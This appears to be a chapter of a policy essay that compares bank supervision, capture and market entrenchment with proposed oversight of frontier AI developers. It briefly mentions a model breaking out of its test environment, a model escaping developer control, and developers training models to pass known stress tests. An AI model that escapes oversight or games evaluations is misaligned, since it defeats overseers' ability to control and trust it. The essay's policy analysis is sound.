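Regulators then raised capital requirements, introduced the annual stress tests and made large banks hold enough cash-like assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. At the biggest American banks, the best-quality capital rose from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12% by 2017. As the example of the two banks shows, this extra capital lets a bank survive losses that would previously have ruined it.

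It is harder to establish how much safer the financial system became. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, cites research in which closely supervised banks had fewer loan losses than their peers and were just as profitable. But regulators choose which banks to watch closely, so those banks might have differed from their peers anyway.

A study by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, which Tarullo also cites, avoids that problem. In 1983 the regulator of American savings institutions moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas and lost most of the office's supervisory staff, so it carried out fewer examinations in the region. Institutions there then took bigger risks than similar ones elsewhere. Because the move had nothing to do with how risky those institutions were, the study is some of the best evidence that examiners restrain banks.

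The evidence on the post-2008 reforms is weaker. In 2016 the economists Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers examined share prices and other market data, and found little sign that investors thought large banks were safer than before the crisis. The banks survived the 2020 pandemic, but governments were supporting their borrowers. The reforms probably lowered the risk of failure, since more capital absorbs more losses, but nobody can say by how much.

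### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its reported capital was well above the legal minimum. It had quadrupled within a few years, mostly by taking deposits from technology companies and their founders. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

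The bank had put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so each one-percentage-point rise in interest rates cut their value by roughly 6%. In 2022 the Fed raised rates by more than four points. The rules let the bank leave these losses out of its capital as long as it didn't sell the bonds. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion of equity, which made it look like the second bank in the example, but at market prices its equity was minus $3 billion, like the first bank's.

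On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold some securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits according to Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026). The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning. Signature Bank failed the same weekend and First Republic within two months.

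Supervisors had plenty of warnings about the bank but did not respond quickly or firmly. A former senior supervisor told Tarullo that "everything" had gone wrong. Supervisors knew that the bank had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed, and that it had given up its protection against rising interest rates. They also knew that when its own models produced alarming results, it changed the models' assumptions and carried on as before. In July 2022 the bank fell short of a new requirement for ready cash, and supervisors seem to have accepted its explanation that the shortfall was merely "operational".

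### Why supervisors held back

Tarullo, who oversaw bank regulation at the Fed for eight years after the crisis, supports strict supervision. But he thinks it will keep failing from time to time, even under leaders who want it to be strict.

One reason is political. In good times hardly anyone wants banks to lend less, and a bank that thinks its examiners are too harsh can complain to their superiors or to Congress. Outsiders can't tell when examiners are too lenient, because the examiners' work is confidential and a bad loan may look sound for years.

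Examiners also have career reasons not to press a concern. If their superiors reject it, they lose influence in the agency, and the bank may start to ignore them. Supervisors told Tarullo that any given bank is unlikely to fail, whereas they are penalized immediately for departing from their leaders' priorities. The inspector general's report on Silicon Valley Bank suggests that supervisory leaders had also made it harder to start formal enforcement.

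Strict leaders can make this worse by sending out lists of dangers to look for. Examiners work through the lists conscientiously because nobody will blame them for doing so, which leaves little time for unlisted dangers. Yet unfamiliar dangers are the main reason for having examiners as well as rules.

Tarullo gives less weight to the usual account of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees because its staff hope to work for them. He argues that banks want to hire rigorous people, and some research suggests that they recruit examiners for their expertise rather than to reward leniency. He gives more weight to the shortage of skilled staff. The combined assets of the five largest banking groups grew from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, while the number of examiners at one of the main federal agencies rose by about 27%.

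The public mostly learns about supervision when a bank fails, so the cases Tarullo relies on leave out every failure that examiners prevented. He acknowledges this but still finds the same faults in the 1980s, 2008 and 2023. His most hopeful suggestion is to have an AI system search for anomalies and to require supervisors to record what they did about each one.

AI examiners would probably face most of these pressures. A developer about to release a profitable model would complain loudly about delay, and few outsiders could judge whether the examiner was right. Tarullo's account suggests that writing into law what officials must do after certain findings would partly remedy this, because inaction would no longer be the easy choice.

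### Rules that follow crises

| Crisis | What governments did next | What happened once memories faded |
|---|---|---|
| Bank failures of the early 1930s | Created federal deposit insurance and separated ordinary banks from investment banks | Congress let them combine again in 1999 |
| Savings and loan failures of the 1980s | Required regulators to act as a bank's capital fell | In 2001 regulators cut the capital needed for many top-rated mortgage securities |
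| Crisis of 2008 | Raised capital requirements and introduced stress tests | In 2018 Congress eased the rules for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size |
| Failures of 2023 | Proposed higher capital requirements | Regulators abandoned the plan and in 2026 proposed a milder one |

Barr warns that calm periods repeatedly lead to efforts to weaken oversight, and says this is happening now. In October 2025 the Fed planned to cut its supervisory staff by 30%. Regulators have told examiners to concentrate on "material financial risks", and a large bank can now count as well managed even if its governance is deficient. Tarullo calls this kind of change "stealth deregulation", because leaders can relax supervision without changing a published rule. Bloomberg's editors complained in May 2026 that officials were still debating how to guard against fast deposit runs, three years after the last one.

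Finance can survive this cycle because economies recover from banking crises, though slowly and painfully. In AI, the same pattern would tend to produce rules designed for the last accident, such as stricter isolation of test environments after the breach of Hugging Face. Those rules would be useful, but they might not help against a different failure in a much more capable model.

### Bank examiners for AI laboratories

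The leading proposal to supervise AI developers like banks came from Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, in a Wall Street Journal commentary of 18 May. Conti-Brown is also a historian of bank supervision. They argued that banks are too complex for legislation alone and "too dynamic for one-time approval", and that the same is true of frontier AI laboratories. Examiners, funded by industry fees, would work inside the laboratories and see confidential information. The Senate would confirm the agency's leaders and the president could dismiss them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily politics.

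Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposes stress tests for AI companies in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, a Financial Times article that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. Without seeing the scenario beforehand, a company would have to show that its staff could override or shut down a system that had, for instance, taken control of a power grid. Hughes would also move chief examiners to a different company every three years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they oversee. One federal agency lets its chief examiners stay at the same bank for five years.

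Hughes would keep his tests secret, following the Fed, which he says hides its scenarios so that banks can't rehearse. But according to Tarullo, the Fed has since yielded to pressure from the banks and released both its scenarios and its model. An AI regulator would come under similar pressure, and a developer that knew the test could train its AI model to pass it.

This kind of supervision would fill a gap in the Frontier Act, whose power to suspend development applies only when catastrophe is imminent. A resident examiner could notice a weak safeguard months earlier and order the company to fix it. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, American law already regulates many financial firms as companies because their products change too quickly to regulate one by one.

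*Experts Everywhere* (2026), from the conservative blog A Plebe's Site, objects to the idea on the grounds that federal agencies leak and Chinese hackers get into them, so they can't be trusted with AI companies' secrets. This is a serious worry, since anyone could use a stolen model. But examiners could work on the company's own computers and take no copies away. They would then add little to the risk its employees already pose.

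Koonin likes the idea of examiners but raises a more fundamental objection. Supervisors have power over banks because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. Koonin calls the banking system "jurisdictionally captive". An AI company that disliked its supervisor, by contrast, could move abroad, spread its work over several countries or publish its models. An American supervisor would also have no authority over foreign developers.

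The best reply is that a legislature can create the equivalent of a bank charter. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, proposes banning training above a compute threshold unless the developer accepts supervision. A company could still leave the country, but it would have to find enough chips and electricity elsewhere, persuade its researchers to follow, and perhaps give up its American customers. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how much power the government already has over a company that stays.

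Banking can also escape supervision more easily than Koonin implies. Banks themselves rarely leave, but much of their business has moved to private credit funds and other lenders outside the banking system. Tarullo thinks these lenders may now threaten financial stability as much as banks do. Bank supervision is still worthwhile even though some lending escapes it, and the same could be true of AI supervision.

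Koonin is right that American supervision would not govern the rest of the world. His objection is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer can publish one from anywhere. For the few companies at the American frontier, his objection shows that supervision would have gaps, but not that it would be useless.

### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a different financial model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

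On 14 July 2026, Hassabis called for a federally overseen standards body along these lines in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body running by the end of the year. In early December it was still a proposal.

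Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version in which the watchdog would report to the SEC, and by 20 July the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that such a body would give companies more certainty than the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, which both companies considered excessive.

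But FINRA depends on much more than its members' goodwill. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that it enforces laws passed by Congress as well as industry standards, and rests on nearly a century of securities law. They quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who says self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but can't replace one. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC behind it. The group expects an AI version with no such agency behind it to be weaker still.

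That is a strong argument against a voluntary body, but a weaker one against a body that Congress creates by law. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, offers the best defence of the idea in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposed it three months before Hassabis did. He would make membership compulsory for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A government agency built from part of CAISI would have to approve every rule. It could also demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the industry's version was inadequate.

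To limit capture by the industry, the body would have two or three more independent governors than industry ones, much as FINRA has 12 and 10. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. The body could also pay engineers around $1 million a year, which Congress would not allow for civil servants. Competing developers would have some interest in strict enforcement, because each would want the others to obey expensive rules.

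Thomas sees another advantage in private status. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the protection of Federal Trade Commission members from dismissal at will by the president, and other independent agencies will probably lose theirs too. A president could not dismiss the board of a private body, but could still influence it politically by dismissing the heads of the agency that approves its rules.

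The government would also still need its own experts, because an agency that can't judge whether a safety rule is adequate will tend to approve whatever the industry sends it. Thomas's plan is therefore more a way to give a public regulator extra money and technical help than a replacement for one. The body would need a law anyway to coordinate a slowdown, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

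### No agreed equivalent of capital

Bank regulators can measure a bank's capital, which protects the bank against its own mistakes and absorbs losses even if examiners misjudge its loans. Both proposals lack an equivalent for AI. Nobody has agreed on anything that regulators could measure in advance and that would then limit the damage if a safeguard failed.

A law could require AI developers to hold reserves or insurance to compensate victims of an accident, and an insurer might insist on better precautions. Reserves could pay for harm caused by an escaped model, but they could not contain it.

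Tarullo's paper contains a good reply, though it isn't about AI developers. Bank regulators can't measure what they care about either. An environmental inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney, but nobody can observe whether a bank has a 1% chance of failing. Capital is only a stand-in for that risk, and banks exploit its flaws. When an early rule required no capital for promises to lend for up to a year, banks made many promises lasting just under a year. Supervision is useful largely because examiners can spot such tricks. It is also much older than the capital rules, which became binding in the United States only in 1985.

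An AI supervisor could therefore start work before perfect measures exist, using rough ones such as how long a company takes to shut down a misbehaving system in an unannounced drill, or how often hired attackers get past its controls. Developers would learn to do well on these measures, as banks did with theirs, so examiners would also have to look for problems the measures didn't capture.

But early bank examiners could rely on judgement because their mistakes were usually tolerable. Tarullo argues that a sensible supervisor lets a few banks fail, since preventing every failure would severely restrict lending. A regulator could accept a similar tradeoff for AI that helps criminals commit fraud, but not for a system that might permanently escape human control.

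## Whether regulation entrenches a few large developers

An AI regulator, whether it resembled a bank supervisor or FINRA, would impose costs that the biggest developers can easily afford. It would also need advice from the few people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for those developers. Critics on the left and the right therefore expect regulation to entrench established firms by protecting them from competition, which can happen even if no one intends it. Other industries provide good evidence that some rules have this effect. In frontier AI, though, the price of computing probably keeps out many more competitors than the rules now before Congress would.

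### Costs, capture and alliances

Rules can protect established firms even without corruption, because complying with them costs about the same whatever a company's size. A developer with a thousand customers spends roughly as much on lawyers, tests and reports as one with a billion, so the expense takes a bigger share of a small company's income.

Regulatory capture involves influence over officials. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek regulation because the state can give them what the market won't, such as subsidies or a bar on new competitors. He wrote that an industry's regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, though his article is now the standard reference for it. An essay published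 by ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman makes a milder claim, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that even a rule that does more good than harm can reduce competition. His examples include drug trials, which large firms can afford more easily than small innovators.

Established firms can also gain from rules that other people sincerely want. Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* draws on his time as an economist at the Federal Trade Commission. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays on moral grounds. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the two groups never had to meet. The bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists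 were wrong about Sunday drinking, though people often use Yandle's theory to discredit a law by pointing out who profits from it.

### A rule that costs $20 million

In this invented example, a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. The last column shows what happens if the law exempts companies that earn less than $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
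|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0 |
| $499 million | 4% | 0 |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $68 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Without the exemption, the law would probably put the smallest company out of business while barely affecting the largest. The exemption solves that problem but creates a smaller one for companies near the $500 million threshold. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in revenue but must spend $20 million on compliance. It might do better to stay below the threshold, or to sell itself to a much larger company that already pays for compliance.

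Congress could phase in the cost as a company's revenue grows. If each company paid 4% of its revenue above $500 million, up to $20 million, only companies with revenue of at least $1 billion would pay the full amount. This is easy to do with a fee but harder with an audit, although a regulator could audit smaller companies less often.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what an AI company can afford, because investors fund years of research before the company has many customers. A company could count as a "large" developer under the Frontier Act with $1 billion of spending over three years and revenue just above $50 million. A $20 million expense would be about 40% of its revenue but only 6% of its average yearly spending. An expense of that size would be a nuisance but is unlikely to decide whether the company survives.

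### Websites and apps under European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a useful test because it took effect for companies of all sizes on one day, 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the firms that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor counts. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using software that made them look like a French user, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

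A week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They mostly kept the big ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, which largely benefited Google and Facebook. By the end of the year, both changes had disappeared overall. But in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% higher in December.

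The effect may have faded because small suppliers adapted, or because websites noticed that nobody was enforcing the law. Regulators did not impose a major fine on this industry until the end of 2020. Use of these suppliers had also been growing for years, which could explain some of the recovery. Johnson and colleagues therefore put more weight on their short-run results.

The study also suggests that regulation can concentrate a market regardless of suppliers' own compliance costs, because a website owner worried about legal risk may prefer a well-known supplier to an unknown one. Similarly, if hospitals were liable for the AI models they used, many would probably buy from the largest developers. Rules on how people use AI, which critics of licensing prefer, could therefore favour large firms too.

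*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported much larger effects. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared from the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The lost apps included some that would have become popular, because developers can't predict which ones people will like. The paper's economic model implies that users lost almost a third of the value they got from apps.

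Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that most of the apps disappeared for another reason. Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps, and its store lost 116,654 in a single day more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop, although European privacy law applied there too. This is a serious objection to the figure of one-third, but it doesn't refute Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law probably did deprive users of some good apps, but far fewer than the one-third figure suggests. A count of apps also doesn't show whether the largest developers gained market share.

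### Cigarettes, vapes and small banks

The 1998 tobacco settlement is a clearer case of entrenchment. The companies that signed it sold nearly all American cigarettes, and they raised prices to cover the cost, including by 45 cents a packet on the day it was announced. A small manufacturer that hadn't signed could have undercut them. To guard against this, the settlement reduced what the companies paid a state if they lost too much of the market to outsiders, unless the state made those outsiders set aside money for future lawsuits. State governments therefore had a financial reason to protect the companies they had sued from competition.

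The protection was imperfect. Within about five years, manufacturers outside the settlement raised their market share from under 1% to roughly 8%, partly by using a loophole that let them reclaim most of the money. The states then closed the loophole.

Restrictions on advertising may also have helped the large tobacco companies, since it is hard for a new brand to attract smokers if it can't advertise. Johnson and colleagues cite three studies that link such restrictions to a more concentrated cigarette market. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the FDA, as did many health campaigners. The company's rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". This alliance closely fits Yandle's theory, though the health campaigners still had good reasons to want the law.

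The FDA's treatment of e-cigarettes is closer to licensing AI. Manufacturers had to show that each product met the public-health test in the 2009 law. By the deadline in September 2020 they had applied for more than six million products. By July 2025 the agency had authorised 39, from four companies, three of which belonged to big tobacco groups. Small firms often couldn't pay for the studies the agency wanted. Licensing reduced legal competition, but the big companies didn't get the whole market, because shops went on selling huge numbers of unauthorised disposable vapes, mostly from China.

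Banking has the best figures on compliance costs by firm size. In a 2015 survey of small American banks, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that compliance made up 8.7% of non-interest expenses at banks with assets under $100 million, and 2.9% at those with $1 billion to $10 billion. The banks estimated these costs themselves, but the gap would remain even if they had exaggerated a good deal.

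Peltzman also blames the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking law, for the departure of many small banks. It probably contributed, but the number of American commercial banks fell from more than 14,000 in the mid-1980s to about 4,000 in 2024, and three-quarters of that fall came before 2010. Much of the fall followed the removal of rules that had stopped banks from opening branches or crossing state lines. Very few new banks opened after 2010, but two Federal Reserve economists, Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimated that at least 75% of the decline in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy made them unprofitable.

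Removing rules can also concentrate a market. Ramzanali and Lenhart say that Washington deregulated airlines, railways and other industries from the late 1970s, and that many of these industries consolidated into oligopolies instead of becoming more competitive.

### The accusation against AI companies

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine-learning group fast.ai, argued against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to a white paper on frontier regulation, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google, and he called licensing "a potent centralization force". He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a strict regulator would have to let the public use only a restricted version. Employees of a few companies would still have the full version and could use it to build better ones. Ambitious people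 would then try to steal it or get a job at the licensing agency.

Howard explains well why licensing could concentrate power, not just profits. But he assumed that developing a model can't be harmful in itself, and the breach of Hugging Face happened during testing.

Amodei's September 2026 essay revived the argument. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson wrote in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) that "Audits are fixed costs a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot." He argued that liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product can do, so it would cost Anthropic more. He pointed out that the essay didn't mention product liability. Amodei has supported liability elsewhere, however, and would keep it alongside safety rules. David Sacks, quoted in the same column, said that if the companies insisted on their own framework it would be "just another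 bid for regulatory capture". Vice President JD Vance told reporters that the companies' requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

Writers on the left had similar suspicions. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believed Amodei's fears were genuine but described the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", because the government would make every company adopt practices Anthropic already followed.

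Erickson adds that Anthropic's investors fund the people who want it regulated. He names Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both give heavily to AI safety groups. These links are real and are a good reason to ask who pays an evaluator, but they are weak evidence of a plan to protect Anthropic. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before Anthropic existed, and the institute now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which would harm Anthropic.

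### The leaked draft bill

A bill that Anthropic drafted is better evidence of what the company wants. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing the draft to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out the main terms. Developers would have to test frontier models, publish the findings and have independent evaluators review them. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee an imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The disaster would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

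Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

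Many of the sharpest critics were safety advocates. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected their reactions. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the Frontier Act, mainly because it would give officials hardly any power to write rules and less power to shut down a model in an emergency. He also criticised the lack of government licensing for auditors, because he expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that a judge deciding on a suspension would have to consider the harm to the developer. He thought the bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said the bill shouldn't override any state laws, because Anthropic's own standard in June was that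 Congress should override them only with something at least as strong.

thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a long reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June framework, meant for discussion, and not a full list of what Anthropic wanted. He said the damage threshold came from California law and agreed that the threshold was due for another look. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". He promised to leave states more room and to look for ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. He also listed improvements since June, including a power for courts to halt a company's internal use of a model and a requirement that developers report a model that breaks out of its test environment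 and gets into outside systems.

Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use but thought the rest missed the point. Under the draft, harm on the scale of the Hugging Face breach would not have justified blocking a model, because the breach killed nobody and did much less than $1 billion in damage. He concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone else.

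The Pentagon had cut off Anthropic in February, and in June export controls had forced it to withdraw its best models for nearly three weeks, so the company had reason to want a judge involved even if it had nothing to hide. But it also had an obvious commercial interest in a high threshold, and it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

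The draft is fairly good evidence that a regulated company will try to weaken the rules that bind it, as Stigler would have expected. It is poor evidence of a plan to drive out start-ups, because the provisions that angered people would help every large developer, including Anthropic's rivals, and would do little to raise small developers' costs.

Hot Air, a conservative site, quotes a critic who says the draft would cover small companies because it defines frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what the critic thinks today's leading models use. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, and if the critic's estimate is too high, a threshold well below it may be needed to cover the leading models at all. More importantly, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's June framework applied only to companies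 that also exceeded a threshold for revenue or research spending. The final bill would affect few start-ups if it kept that test, but the critic's objection would be reasonable if it used computation alone.

### Companies that fight the rules

The largest companies don't all want regulation, which suggests that it doesn't reliably protect them. Mark Zuckerberg told Trump in August that he opposed a national AI regulator, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. That month he published an essay arguing that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership". Meta put $65 million into political campaigns for the 2026 elections as part of its push on AI, though it later withdrew $25 million, thezvi reports. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 two years earlier.

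This counts against a united industry plot, but it doesn't show that rules are harmless to competition. A company may fight a rule that costs it money and still gain from it if the rule costs its rivals more. Cigarette makers resisted regulation for decades, and some of the regulation ended up protecting them. Opponents of a regulator may also try to shape it. One person briefed on Zuckerberg's call said he hadn't asked Trump to abandon the plan, only to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch views. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, noted that the industry would run either of the bodies the White House was considering. Stigler's theory applies more easily to an industry-run body than to an agency with its own staff and budget.

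In September, Trump made a related argument by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to Times Leader's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’*. Companies hardly ever do, but the AI executives are asking for rules they expect to survive, as Philip Morris did in 2009. Trump's complaint also conflicts with the accusation of capture, because a law can't both ruin the leading companies and protect them from competition.

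A company can also have a less sinister reason to want binding rules. If it slows down alone, it loses customers to other developers, but it may lose very little if they all slow down too. An executive worried about safety and one worried only about rivals could therefore ask for the same law, so arguments about their motives are seldom resolved. A rule's effect on competition depends on what it requires and who has to obey it.

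Most proposed rules exempt small developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on the largest frontier companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that Anthropic's support for SB 53 partly reflected lessons from the more onerous SB 1047.

Few companies develop frontier models, mainly because training is so expensive. Howard put the cost of a leading model at about $100 million in 2023. Barnett more recently estimated that frontier training needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the chips alone would cost between $310 million and $3.1 billion, though a developer can rent them. A company that can raise that much money can pay for an audit. Howard himself lists other advantages unrelated to regulation, such as Google's data, in-house chips and enormous number of users.

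Delay could hurt newcomers more than fees do. A large company waiting three months for approval can keep selling its older models, while a start-up waiting on its only product has nothing to sell. Mandatory approval would therefore harm competition more than disclosure or audits would, even if the paperwork cost the same.

### What a ban would do to competition

Even a ban that applies to everyone can favour existing developers, depending on what it forbids. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap new training but leave existing models in use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could go on selling models that no newcomer could legally match, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Better algorithms would normally allow smaller models to catch up, but the treaty would also restrict research on such algorithms.

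The Sanders–Casar bill would be harder on the leading developers than on any start-up because it would forbid possessing systems with certain abilities, and the leaders own most of those systems.

A ban only on superintelligence might leave the industry less concentrated than licensing would, because it would stop the leaders at some level of capability and let the others catch up. Erickson says that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leaders stopped and the rest kept their present pace, the gap would close in about four months, or somewhat longer if the followers had been learning from the leaders' new models. Under licensing, a leader with a licence could move further ahead while its competitors waited for theirs. A ban would also deal with Howard's main fear, that a few organisations will have sole access to an enormously powerful technology, because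 nobody would have it.

The monopoly that Ball fears would return, though, if the ban ended with the single monitored project that Scher and colleagues envisage.

### Open-weight models

Safety and competition conflict most directly over open-weight models. These are the main check on the closed developers' prices, and small companies can build on them without training their own. Howard argues that they also make society safer, because thousands of outside experts can study them and prepare defences. But developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a law requiring them to be able to shut down, update or monitor their most capable models would in practice stop them from publishing those models.

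Closed developers would gain from such a law whatever its purpose. Meta would have more to lose than Anthropic, which may help explain why their leaders disagree. These competing interests don't prove bad faith on either side, since a dangerous model that nobody can recall is a real problem.

In August the Trump administration told developers that it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, according to Mint's *Trump accuses Congress of seeking to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’*. This spares developers some expense but gives up the only chance to examine a model while its developer still controls it. A better compromise would be to test the most capable open models once, before publication, and drop the duties that developers can't carry out afterwards. Models that failed would have to stay closed, but the rest would still compete with closed models, so competition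 would suffer only where testers had found a specific danger.

Hot Air points out that Amodei's proposed law would bind only American companies, while Chinese developers publish new models almost every month, some up to 30 times cheaper to use. Strict American rules might therefore push customers towards Chinese models instead of Anthropic, as the FDA's rules left room for Chinese vapes. If Congress then barred Chinese models too, it would protect the leading American developers from their cheapest competitors. Five Democratic senators, quoted by Mint, feared that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" would make Chinese models look more predictable by comparison. They wanted permanent testing written into law, which would at least let American developers know in advance what they had to do.

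### Ways to limit entrenchment

Exempting small companies is the simplest way to avoid entrenching large ones, and nearly every serious proposal does so. It works well as long as the largest companies build the most dangerous models. But a small company could copy or improve a larger one's model and produce something hazardous for much less money, and a law with a high spending threshold wouldn't cover it. Legislators could require every developer, however small, to report serious incidents, which takes little work unless something goes wrong, and require audits only of the largest.

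Paying evaluators independently is harder but probably more important. Karpf asks who would pay people to sit in Anthropic's offices, when the company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects evaluators earning a fifth as much as the staff beside them would soon apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron while collecting large fees from it.

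An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay the auditors from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

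Congress could do the same for AI with a levy on developers or on sellers of computing power, and Anthropic itself suggested random assignment in its June framework. The main limit is the number of qualified people. Gujarat had plenty of firms that could measure smoke, but only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Several of those have close ties to the companies or their investors, and choosing at random from such a short list would not make the evaluators much more independent.

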